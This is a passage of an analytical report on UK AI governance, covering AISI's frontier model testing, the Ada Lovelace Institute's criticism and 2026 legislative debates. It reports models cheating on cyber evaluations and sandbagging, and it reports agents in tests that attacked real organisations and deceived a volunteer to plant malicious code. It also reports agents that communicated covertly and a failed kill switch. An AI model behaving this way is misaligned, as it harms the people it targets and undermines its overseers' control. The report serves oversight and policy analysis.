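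The board chose George Williamson, whose background closely matched its requirements, as chief executive. He came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which designs specialist tools for national security. HMGCC confirmed his move to the Turing when it named his successor that May.

It also matched the security mission that the independent panel recommended in its 2026 review for UKRI. The panel also wanted the Turing to bring back external scientific advice, set its priorities openly and agree with EPSRC how to measure value for money. Some of these demands would do more to restrain management than to please ministers. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would then judge. On 30 November 2026 a review found that the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute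 making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

The change was still incomplete that autumn. In October the Turing advertised for a scientist to lead work on "sovereign language modelling", a subject close to Kyle's request for sovereign capability. The advertisement, on the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* page, also lists environment and sustainability among the institute's missions, alongside defence and fundamental research in AI. Employers often reuse such wording, so the list may reflect the template more than the strategy. The institute had not dropped frontier AI either. In April it held a public lecture on making institutions resilient to it, according to C2D3's *The Turing Lectures* (2026).

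Florian Ostmann and Chris Thomas, two of the people who had connected the Turing with regulators, left to join the Data Science Institute at the London School of Economics (LSE), which announced the move in March 2026. Ostmann had been the Turing's director of AI governance and regulatory innovation and had led its work on the AI Standards Hub. Thomas had run a project on whether British regulators were ready for AI and had regularly advised them. Their new jobs include building up policymakers' knowledge of AI, according to LSE (2026). Helen Margetts, a senior adviser to the LSE institute who had directed a programme at the Turing and sat on Ada's first board, welcomed them.

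LSE did not say why they had moved, and academics change jobs for many reasons. Still, people in the government's own discussions in 2023 had praised the standards hub, and readiness to regulate AI was one of Ada's main concerns. The expertise stayed in Britain, but the national institute for AI lost two of the people who had provided it.

### Influence or absorption

Researchers who joined the government's work might have changed what it did, or the government might have absorbed them. If they changed it, AISI would have broadened its work in the direction they wanted and kept it broad after ministers lost interest. If the government absorbed them, they would have worked less on their own subjects and become less critical, and the government would have got its way whenever the two sides wanted different things. The friendly statements of November 2023 are consistent with both outcomes, so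 they don't show which one happened.

The grants are the best evidence of influence on AISI. It paid for research into hospitals, workplaces and public services, which a body concerned only with catastrophic risks would have left to others. But the sums were small, and AISI's larger awards since then have gone to alignment. Neff and Stilgoe received their grants after criticising the agenda from outside, which suggests that researchers could be useful to AISI without joining its work first.

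Cooperation with AISI probably did not cause the changes at the Turing that look like absorption. The institute's leaders cooperated in 2023, and by 2026 it had a chief executive from a government security body and had lost senior governance staff. But Kyle could put pressure on the Turing because the state paid most of its core costs, and he would have had the same power if the institute had refused to host any events. He also asked for defence and sovereign capability, not for more testing of frontier models. Critics at the Turing had not gone quiet either, as Leslie's article shows.

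The Alan Turing Institute's leaders may have hoped in 2023 that being useful to ministers would make the institute more secure, but two years later ministers threatened to review its funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the government more openly, but ministers could not have made the same threat against it because most of its money came from the Nuffield Foundation.

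## What testing frontier models shows and what it leaves out

The value of the government's testing programme depends heavily on what its tests can show. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing a model could not show that the model or any product built on it was safe. AISI had already conceded much of this, but it thought tests could still warn governments of danger.

### One test, from access to result

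In April 2026 AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had just announced, could carry out cyberattacks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally runs such tests through an API, a connection over which testers send a model tasks while the model stays on the company's computers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, lists what AISI staff needed from a developer: the version customers would get, a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the ability to turn safeguards off. Without the last two, testers would learn how often a model refuses to help an attacker, but not how much it could help one who got past the refusals.

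AISI staff design the test before they receive the model, because the company may be about to release it. They write down the tasks and scoring rules and draft the report. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If these turn up something worrying, AISI adds a week or two of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks of attacks by experts or trials with volunteers. In 2024, AISI described this sequence as an ideal it was still working towards.

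AISI tests models' hacking ability partly with *capture the flag* tasks. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blogger's summary of the results. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

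A real attack requires many such steps in the right order, so AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from surveying a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that this would take human experts about 20 hours, The Decoder reported. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" over its predecessors.

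Three successes prove that the model could take over this particular network, but not how it would do against a company whose security staff were watching for intruders. AISI was soon building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The seven failures prove even less, because another user might get more out of the same model. In an earlier experiment, AISI raised one model's score on its cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points in two weeks, just by improving the model's instructions and tools.

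### Gaming the tests

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its criticism in *Safety first?* on 17 May 2024. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits the piece to Davies, Strait and Birtwistle. The full study, *Under the radar?*, followed in July. Ada's researchers had reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 people in the winter and early spring. Four worked for companies that develop foundation models and four for independent evaluators. Ada placed the other eight in academia and civil society, though its list of participants describes six as academics, one as a consultant and one as working for a government body. The culture department supported the project through UKRI but did not endorse the findings, according to Ada's *Evaluation of foundation models*.

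According to Ada's notes, 13 of the 16 interviewees thought an evaluation can show that a model is unsafe but can never prove it safe. Sixteen interviews are too few to show what the whole field thinks, but several of these people ran evaluations for a living and had little reason to belittle them.

Developers can game the tests. A company can train its model on the questions testers will ask, which Ada compared with seeing the exam paper before the exam. This may also happen by accident, since published test questions can end up in the text on which developers train models. A company can also choose the tests on which its model does well.

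AISI kept the details of its methods secret and chose for itself which risks to test. Ada also suggested keeping some test questions confidential, but recognised that this would reduce public accountability because outsiders could not check them.

A model can game a test even when the test is kept secret. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability (*Updates on AISI's work*). A model might, for instance, find the answer in a file that testers forgot to remove, and get the same score as if it had broken into the system. A model can also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, which can lead testers to miss a dangerous ability. AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that had reasoned openly about sandbagging unprompted, although in a few cases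 a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. The search could have missed a model that sandbagged without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

Ada also complained that tests covered some risks much better than others. Most ethics and safety tests dealt with text, and English dominated the research. Ada found very few tests that measured whether people relied too heavily on a model's answers. One interviewee said that testers checking whether a model will help with weapons know what sort of threat to look for, whereas a discriminatory answer is harder to define.

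AISI had shown that testers could measure some kinds of bias. In one study, its staff asked a language model to suggest careers for fictional teenagers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

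AISI staff promised more work on societal impacts, and some followed, but bias does not seem to have become a regular subject. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes many on hacking and safeguards, but none of the titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. AISI publishes only some of its results, so it may have done more, but on the public record Ada's complaint about coverage still holds.

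### The version that people use

A company may also release a different model from the one it gave to testers. Developers keep adjusting their models, and customers can *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on their own data. Ada warned that such small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and undo its safety features. It described a "bait-and-switch" risk, in which billions of people use a different version from the one AISI examined.

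AISI's later results support this argument. A month after first testing Mythos, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each range, luck could explain some of the improvement, but anyone who relied on the April result in May would have underestimated the model.

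AISI acknowledges the problem, warning that companies can update models after release and that it sometimes tests a model with different safeguards from those the public gets. In 2024 it was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that companies could supply sooner, but it acknowledged that nobody knew how to define whether a proxy was similar enough to the released model. It also proposed testing again after any significant update. Retesting would help, but AISI had said in February 2024 that it could not test every released model.

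### A model that passes and a service that fails

Ada had argued in 2023 that the danger of an AI system depends partly on where people use it, and this became Ada's most fundamental objection to relying on model tests. Suppose a city council builds a service on a frontier model to mark its tenants' 10,000 repair requests a year as urgent or routine. The model has done well in AISI's tests, where its safeguards were hard to break and it could not finish either of the simulated cyberattacks. It marks 98% of the council's requests correctly.

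That still leaves 200 mistakes a year. One tenant, writing in her second language, reports that her children have been sleepy and had headaches since a man came to look at the boiler. An experienced clerk would suspect carbon monoxide and send an engineer at once. The service treats the message as a routine health question and suggests seeing a doctor. When the service was new, a clerk read every message and would have caught the mistake, but the council has since cut the clerk's job because the service was so accurate.

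To find this danger, someone would have had to try the service on real tenants' messages, check whether its mistakes fell mostly on people with weak English, and watch what the council's staff did. AISI could not have found it by testing the model more thoroughly, because the danger came partly from a staffing decision.

Ada compared this with testing medicines. A company that tests a cancer drug knows roughly who will take it and why, so a regulator can weigh the benefits against the side effects. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list or test all its uses. Some of Ada's interviewees therefore wanted evaluators to start from a particular application, as they said other industries do. Ada suggested that AISI work on such tests with sectoral regulators, perhaps starting with Red Box, an AI tool that the government was piloting.

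The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had never claimed that its tests could do this job. Its founders had ruled out certifying systems as safe, and in February 2024 it wrote that its tests were "not comprehensive assessments". It presented them as an early warning and a second check on the companies' own work. In its October post, it added that the science was too new for independent testers to certify models and that automated tests did not mirror real use. AISI also accepted that factors outside a model affect the risk, and was opening its systemic safety grants.

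Ada and AISI therefore agreed about most of the limits. Ada criticised AISI for failing to provide "appropriate assurance", although AISI had openly said that it did not claim to provide this. But the government had called AISI a safety institute, and a council or hospital could easily mistake its approval of a model's safeguards for approval of the model. Ada was right that no other public body was doing the remaining assurance work in many of the places where people would use these systems.

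The argument about use is weaker for hacking, as it is for weapons. A model that can take over a corporate network is dangerous in the hands of any skilled criminal, so it makes sense to test the model directly.

Ada also had a more favourable view of evaluations than the headlines about its work suggested. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, Andrew Strait said that policymakers were right to see a role for them. The July report recommends investing in evaluations and ranks their possible uses by how practical each was at the time, with exploring risks first, investigating a particular model second, and compulsory testing before release last. The low ranking of compulsory testing was awkward for Ada because it had called in May for legal powers to block unsafe models, and regulators would need reliable tests to use those powers fairly.

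### What the tests have found

In December 2025 AISI published trends from its tests of more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which a person with one to three years' experience could do. Two years later they completed half. The length of the tasks they could complete without help was doubling about every eight months.

In biology, AISI compared non-experts who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure involving viruses, though the likely range was wide, from 2.8 to 7.9 times. If one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about one in three succeeded with a model. Officials had admitted in 2023 that they did not know whether these models helped more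 than a web search. This result is evidence that the models can, although workable instructions are still far from a weapon.

AISI's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. This took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That comparison covers only two models and only requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. AISI found much weaker protection in other models and on other subjects, and found that more capable models were not reliably better protected.

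AISI also tested skills a system would need to copy itself to other computers. Success on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, though models struggled with the later stages. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any had tried to copy itself without being told to.

Some people doubted how much the hacking results mattered. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair reason not to treat a test score as a forecast, but it is weaker evidence about whether the ability is real, since safeguards, defenders and a shortage of willing attackers could all have limited the damage.

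### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving its research systems. They found that some AI agents being tested in a simulated attack had gone beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account, *Incident Report* (2026), in August.

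Staff had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave, because most of the actions came from one connected line of activity, and some agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

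In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm in them had depended on people being careful.

The test conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the task was impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI could not tell how far the agents had treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional exercise. Scientific American reported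 that AISI still considered the Mythos case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents involving their own models only days earlier. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the disclosures were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. That suspicion fits AISI's report much less well, because AISI sells no models and had to admit that it had set up the test badly and had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

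Both sides of the argument about evaluation can cite the incident. Before the public could use these models in that form, testing had exposed behaviour that AISI did not expect. But the test was meant to measure hacking skill, and staff discovered the behaviour through a security alarm, not a score. The agents' behaviour also depended on internet access, missing filters and badly written instructions, which is close to Ada's point that safety depends on how people use a system.

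After the accident, AISI used simulations to test safely for similar behaviour. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

### Effects on the people who talk to chatbots

AISI has also studied some of the social effects that critics accused ministers of neglecting. Its researchers measured people's opinions on political issues before and after conversations with different models. Larger models were more persuasive, and training a model specifically to persuade had an even bigger effect. Such training also tended to make the model's claims less accurate.

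Another study, by AISI, found more reassuringly that people who researched political issues with a chatbot in an experiment ended up as well informed as people who searched the internet. AISI noted that other researchers had found worse effects. About a third of British chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

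AISI also asked 2,028 people in the UK whether they had used AI for companionship or emotional support. A third had done so in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When one companion service broke down, users posted in large numbers on an online forum, and many described anxiety or trouble sleeping.

This research makes it hard to claim that AISI cares only about distant catastrophes, but it mostly concerns people who choose to talk to a chatbot. A study of persuasion is of little use to the people the 2023 open letter was about, who had been judged by software that a lender, an employer or the police used, often without their knowledge.

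### How speculative the frontier risks were

The letter's signatories had accused ministers of concentrating on speculation, but the risk of AI hacking is no longer speculative. A model can take over a simulated company network, and agents have tried to deceive a real person to plant malicious code. The government put cyberattacks on its agenda in 2023, when models could barely do an apprentice's work, so its early interest in frontier AI looks justified on this subject.

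The evidence on biological weapons is less complete. AISI has shown that models can help beginners with parts of the work, but the further steps to an attack are untested.

The tests give only limited support to the fear that humanity will lose control of AI. The agents in July did things nobody had asked them to do, which is part of that fear. But they were still trying to finish the task AISI had set, and AISI could shut them down within the hour. A much more capable system might be harder to stop, but that is a prediction about future models.

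Claims about human extinction remain untested, and no laboratory could run the experiment. A model's ability to take 32 steps through a simulated network is very little evidence of whether a later model could defeat every human effort to contain it. People who take the risk seriously can reasonably point to the speed of progress, but their critics can still say that the argument rests on extrapolation. The signatories had a stronger case on existential risk, which their letter had named, than on hacking.

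AISI's tests measure what frontier models can do. They do not compare the danger from those capabilities with the damage from simpler systems already in use, so the results do not show that frontier AI deserved priority over present harms.

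## Voluntary access or legal powers

AISI can test only the models that developers choose to share. Before the Bletchley summit, four companies (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) promised to let it examine their most advanced models before release. The promise was not legally binding, so a company that released a model without letting AISI examine it first would face embarrassment at most.

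Six months later, in *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that these agreements were starting to break down, and that three of the four companies had not given AISI the access it had requested to their latest models. Ada based this on press reports and did not name the three. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were more cautious that month. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, they expressed concern at "suggestions" that AISI had been unable to access some models, and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and report its reasons. Ada did not explain whether the companies had refused outright or were still negotiating terms when they launched their models. A law would help much more with a refusal than with a dispute over how to keep an unreleased model secure.

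Even when a company cooperated, AISI usually just sent tasks to the model and could not inspect its training data. Ada thought this made it very hard to tell whether a model had dangerous abilities that nobody had foreseen. For example, a tester who knew that the data included hundreds of papers on making viruses spread more easily would know to ask the model about that.

The companies did become more cooperative. By October 2025 AISI had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the summer of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defending his own policy, claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

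### The powers Ada asked for

Ada wanted Parliament to replace the promises with legal duties. AISI and the sectoral regulators could then compel a developer to hand over a model, its training data and the accompanying documents, including estimates of energy and water use and information on labour practices. Ada thought Britain could impose these duties alone as a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, though it also wanted ministers to seek common terms with the United States and the European Union.

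AISI and the other regulators would also be able to block the release of a model or product that seemed too unsafe, and take unsafe products off the market. Ada gave the example of voice cloning, which fraudsters were already using widely.

Ada accepted that all this, and the product tests it wanted AISI to develop with sectoral regulators, would be expensive. It estimated that established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that regulating AI might cost more because skilled staff and computing power are expensive. Fees or levies on industry could cover some of this, as they do in medicines and finance. In 2026 AISI's American counterpart had about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI's budget was therefore around $80 million, well short of Ada's figure, and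 it went on research and testing, not enforcement.

### How far AI resembles a medicine

Ada based its case on the regulation of medicines. A company that wants to sell a heart drug in Britain has to produce trial results, and the regulator helps decide what the trials measure, such as deaths over two years. If the harms outweigh the benefits, the regulator can refuse to let the company sell it, a power known as *pre-market approval*. Ada argued that a testing regime is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It compared the British system for AI to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and the regulator could not reject a drug.

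The comparison with drug regulation is strongest on incentives. Drug companies pay for careful trials because they cannot sell their drugs without them, and Ada expected AI testing to develop in the public interest once developers needed permission too. On this view, the poor quality of AI tests in 2024 was itself a reason to legislate.

But "only meaningful" goes too far, because AISI's tests can be useful even if it cannot stop a launch. If AISI found, three weeks before a release, that a model could break into a common type of hospital network, the government's security staff could tell hospitals to fix the weakness before the release.

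The comparison with drugs also fails because a drug has a known use and a general-purpose model does not, as Ada itself pointed out. This difference is an argument against Ada's proposal to license models, because a regulator could not add up all the benefits and harms in advance. Approval works much better for a particular product, such as an AI assistant for hospitals. A regulator would also need a pass mark it could defend in court, and most of the specialists Ada interviewed thought no evaluation could prove a model safe.

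A bigger problem is that a British refusal applies only in Britain. That works for drugs, since British pharmacies do not stock a refused drug and few patients take it. But people in other countries can still use a refused AI model to attack British computers, and if the developer publishes the model itself, anyone in Britain can download it. Even in Ada's own example, a fraudster abroad could still telephone a pensioner in Leeds in her grandson's voice. The power to block a release therefore works best against harm from products that companies sell in Britain, such as hiring tools, and does much less about the hackers and weapon-makers who most worried ministers.

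Ada could also have borrowed the British rule that a drug trial needs official permission, even though the company has nothing to sell yet. The powers Ada requested in 2024 applied mainly to release, but in 2026 AI agents attacked outside organisations while companies were still testing them.

### The case for goodwill

Ministers had a reasonable case for keeping the arrangement voluntary. AISI wants things from developers that are hard to write into a statute, such as versions of a model that have not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A company under compulsion might supply only what the law listed. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that its "trusted relationships" enabled it to test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

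Legal powers need not end this kind of cooperation. As Ada pointed out, drug companies help their regulators decide what trials should measure. But AI developers might be able to avoid a British regulator more easily than drug companies can. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the leading models come from firms with headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If Parliament required OpenAI to submit a model before selling it in Britain, OpenAI might comply, or it might launch there six months late, which would give American firms using the model an advantage over their British competitors. A Chinese developer that gives its model away would have less reason to comply, because it would have few British sales to lose.

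The government also wanted Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and argued that regulating AI by its uses left room for innovation. The European Union already imposes binding duties on some AI systems, so a developer that prepares documents for the EU could send copies to the British government at little extra cost. But the EU's market is more than six times the size of Britain's, so a company might accept terms there that it would refuse in Britain. Any estimate of how much investment a British law would drive away is a guess.

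### The bill that did not appear

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In January 2025 ministers agreed with a committee of MPs that AI needed its own legislation. They said they would shortly consult on binding rules and would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But they meant to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role", so it could have gained a permanent place in law without any right to demand access to a model.

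No bill followed. In December 2025 the LabourList article, whose writer wanted a ban on AI cleverer than people, blamed this on "competing priorities". The next month a speaker in the House of Lords complained that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules without knowing when or whether they would come (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If that is right, the prospect of regulation was reducing business confidence without providing any of the protection that regulation would.

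That June, Lord Holmes, a peer who had tried to create an AI regulator through his own bill, cited Ada when he called in the Lords for legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table but did not introduce the missing bill.

### The breaches of 2026

That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left those models connected to the internet.

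The Hugging Face attack was the more alarming of the two. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them carried out the attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI admitted to incidents involving American federal agencies. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

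These incidents changed what a useful law would have to contain. A regulator with power only over releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Britain also had no rule requiring AI developers to report such incidents. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko used a cyber security bill to propose statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government resisted the single regulator and rejected a national "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

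### The American block

AISI then lost access to new models for a reason that Ada had not discussed in 2024. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete explained to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

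Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. British MPs had warned in July that Britain could lose access to AI "at the whim of its partners", as the committee chair put it in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*.

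On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the block, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

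This episode weakens the case for both voluntary access and legal powers. Under the voluntary system, AISI could only wait for diplomats when it stopped receiving models. But a British statute might not have helped much. A legal duty would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to resist the White House's request, but they could also have complied with the duty by keeping their new models out of Britain until Washington was satisfied. A British access law would work much better with American agreement, so Ada's call to align with the United States now looks more important than it did in 2024.

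### Parliament's proposals and ministers' plans

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the launch of dangerous ones, and that AISI has no statutory power. The committee wanted a single AI regulator and heavier duties for riskier systems. Developers of high-risk systems might need approval before releasing them, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* explains that the committee's reasons ranged from discrimination and privacy to systems that override instructions, for which it cited the July breach at OpenAI. Ada uses "safety" in a similarly broad sense.

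The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a private member's bill that month, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around the human authorities. Ministers would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that someone could use to develop such a system. The definition avoids the question of how intelligent a machine is, but it would be hard to apply to a system that did not yet exist, so the bill would rely mainly on its rules on precursors. The second reading was due on 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one had no government support.

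Byrne's committee questioned four companies on 13 October. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be mandatory, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said some should be, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a legal framework and talked about standards instead, while Rob Sherman of Meta praised Britain's existing regulators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

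This makes it harder to argue that compulsion would end OpenAI's and Anthropic's cooperation with AISI. But large companies can have selfish reasons to want regulation, because they can afford lawyers that smaller rivals cannot. In September the chairman of the American competition regulator had warned that AI companies' requests for new rules could look like "moat digging". It is also easier for a company to support mandatory rules in general than a power to stop its own next product.

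OpenAI and Anthropic came close to offering a voluntary way to stop dangerous models. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could halt the training or release of a model it controlled. Both warned that they could not always switch off a model that another firm was running, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. The company would also decide whether the evidence was convincing.

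Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough requests, LBC reported in *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch without a regulator's order, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen if AISI objected and the company disagreed. De Zoete told the hearing that AISI could not stop a release it considered dangerous, and Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, accepted that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

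Ministers' own plans that month were mostly defensive. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected. The government would also use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers did. Two pilots had already dealt with more than 1,000 weaknesses, and a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known ones from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. These measures would help even against a model from a country that ignored British law, but they gave AISI no power over developers.

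Narayan had told Reuters in the summer that ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary system no longer protected the public. It is unclear what would meet that condition. When American officials asked companies in September to keep new models from AISI, ministers treated the request as a matter for negotiation.

### Ten gaps, and what Ada had asked for

Byrne's committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. The regulator would be able to demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept,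 and AISI would advise them on the evidence.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Some of them match what Ada had asked for in *Safety first?* two and a half years earlier:

| Gap identified by the committee | Ada's position in May 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | A broad definition of safety, but no thresholds | Partial |
| Legal powers of access to models | Compulsory access to models, training data and documents | Close |
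| Independent verification of safety claims | Public-interest testing that does not depend on companies' standards | Close |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | No specific demand | None |
| Safety evidence before release | Approval before a product goes on sale | Close |
| Compulsory incident reporting | No specific demand | None |
| Power to restrict or halt | Power to block releases and withdraw products | Close |
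| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Only the general power to block | Partial |
| Liability and redress | Redress as an aim, without detailed proposals | Partial |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No specific demand | None |

The four close matches are the core of Ada's case. Where Ada had made no specific request in 2024, the committee was responding to problems that had since become much more visible. Agents had escaped during tests, and former employees told MPs about contracts and financial pressures that discouraged staff from raising concerns. Ada had touched on two of these subjects in 2023, when it proposed that developers notify the government of very large training runs and that the taskforce keep a register of AI harms.

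The ten gaps omit some of Ada's demands. None concerns the cost of regulation, or the energy and labour that go into a model. None concerns testing products with sectoral regulators either, which Ada had thought was perhaps the most important change AISI could make. The committee did want a fresh assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed significantly, which would partly address Ada's complaint that companies can alter a model after testing.

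Ada wanted AISI itself to have the power to block a release, whereas the committee wanted AISI to remain a source of technical advice and another body to hold the powers. The committee's approach might preserve some of the goodwill that ministers valued, because a company's engineers could talk to AISI's scientists without facing the official who might ban their model. The engineers would probably still be careful, because AISI's findings could reach that official.

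### Who gave evidence

The matches do not show that Ada persuaded the committee. Ada's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, gave evidence to the human rights inquiry in October 2025, as recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The members later made the same complaint as Ada, that regulators could not stop a dangerous system before release. But the committee says it also heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warning that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. The report covered both discrimination and loss of control, so both witnesses could find something they wanted in it.

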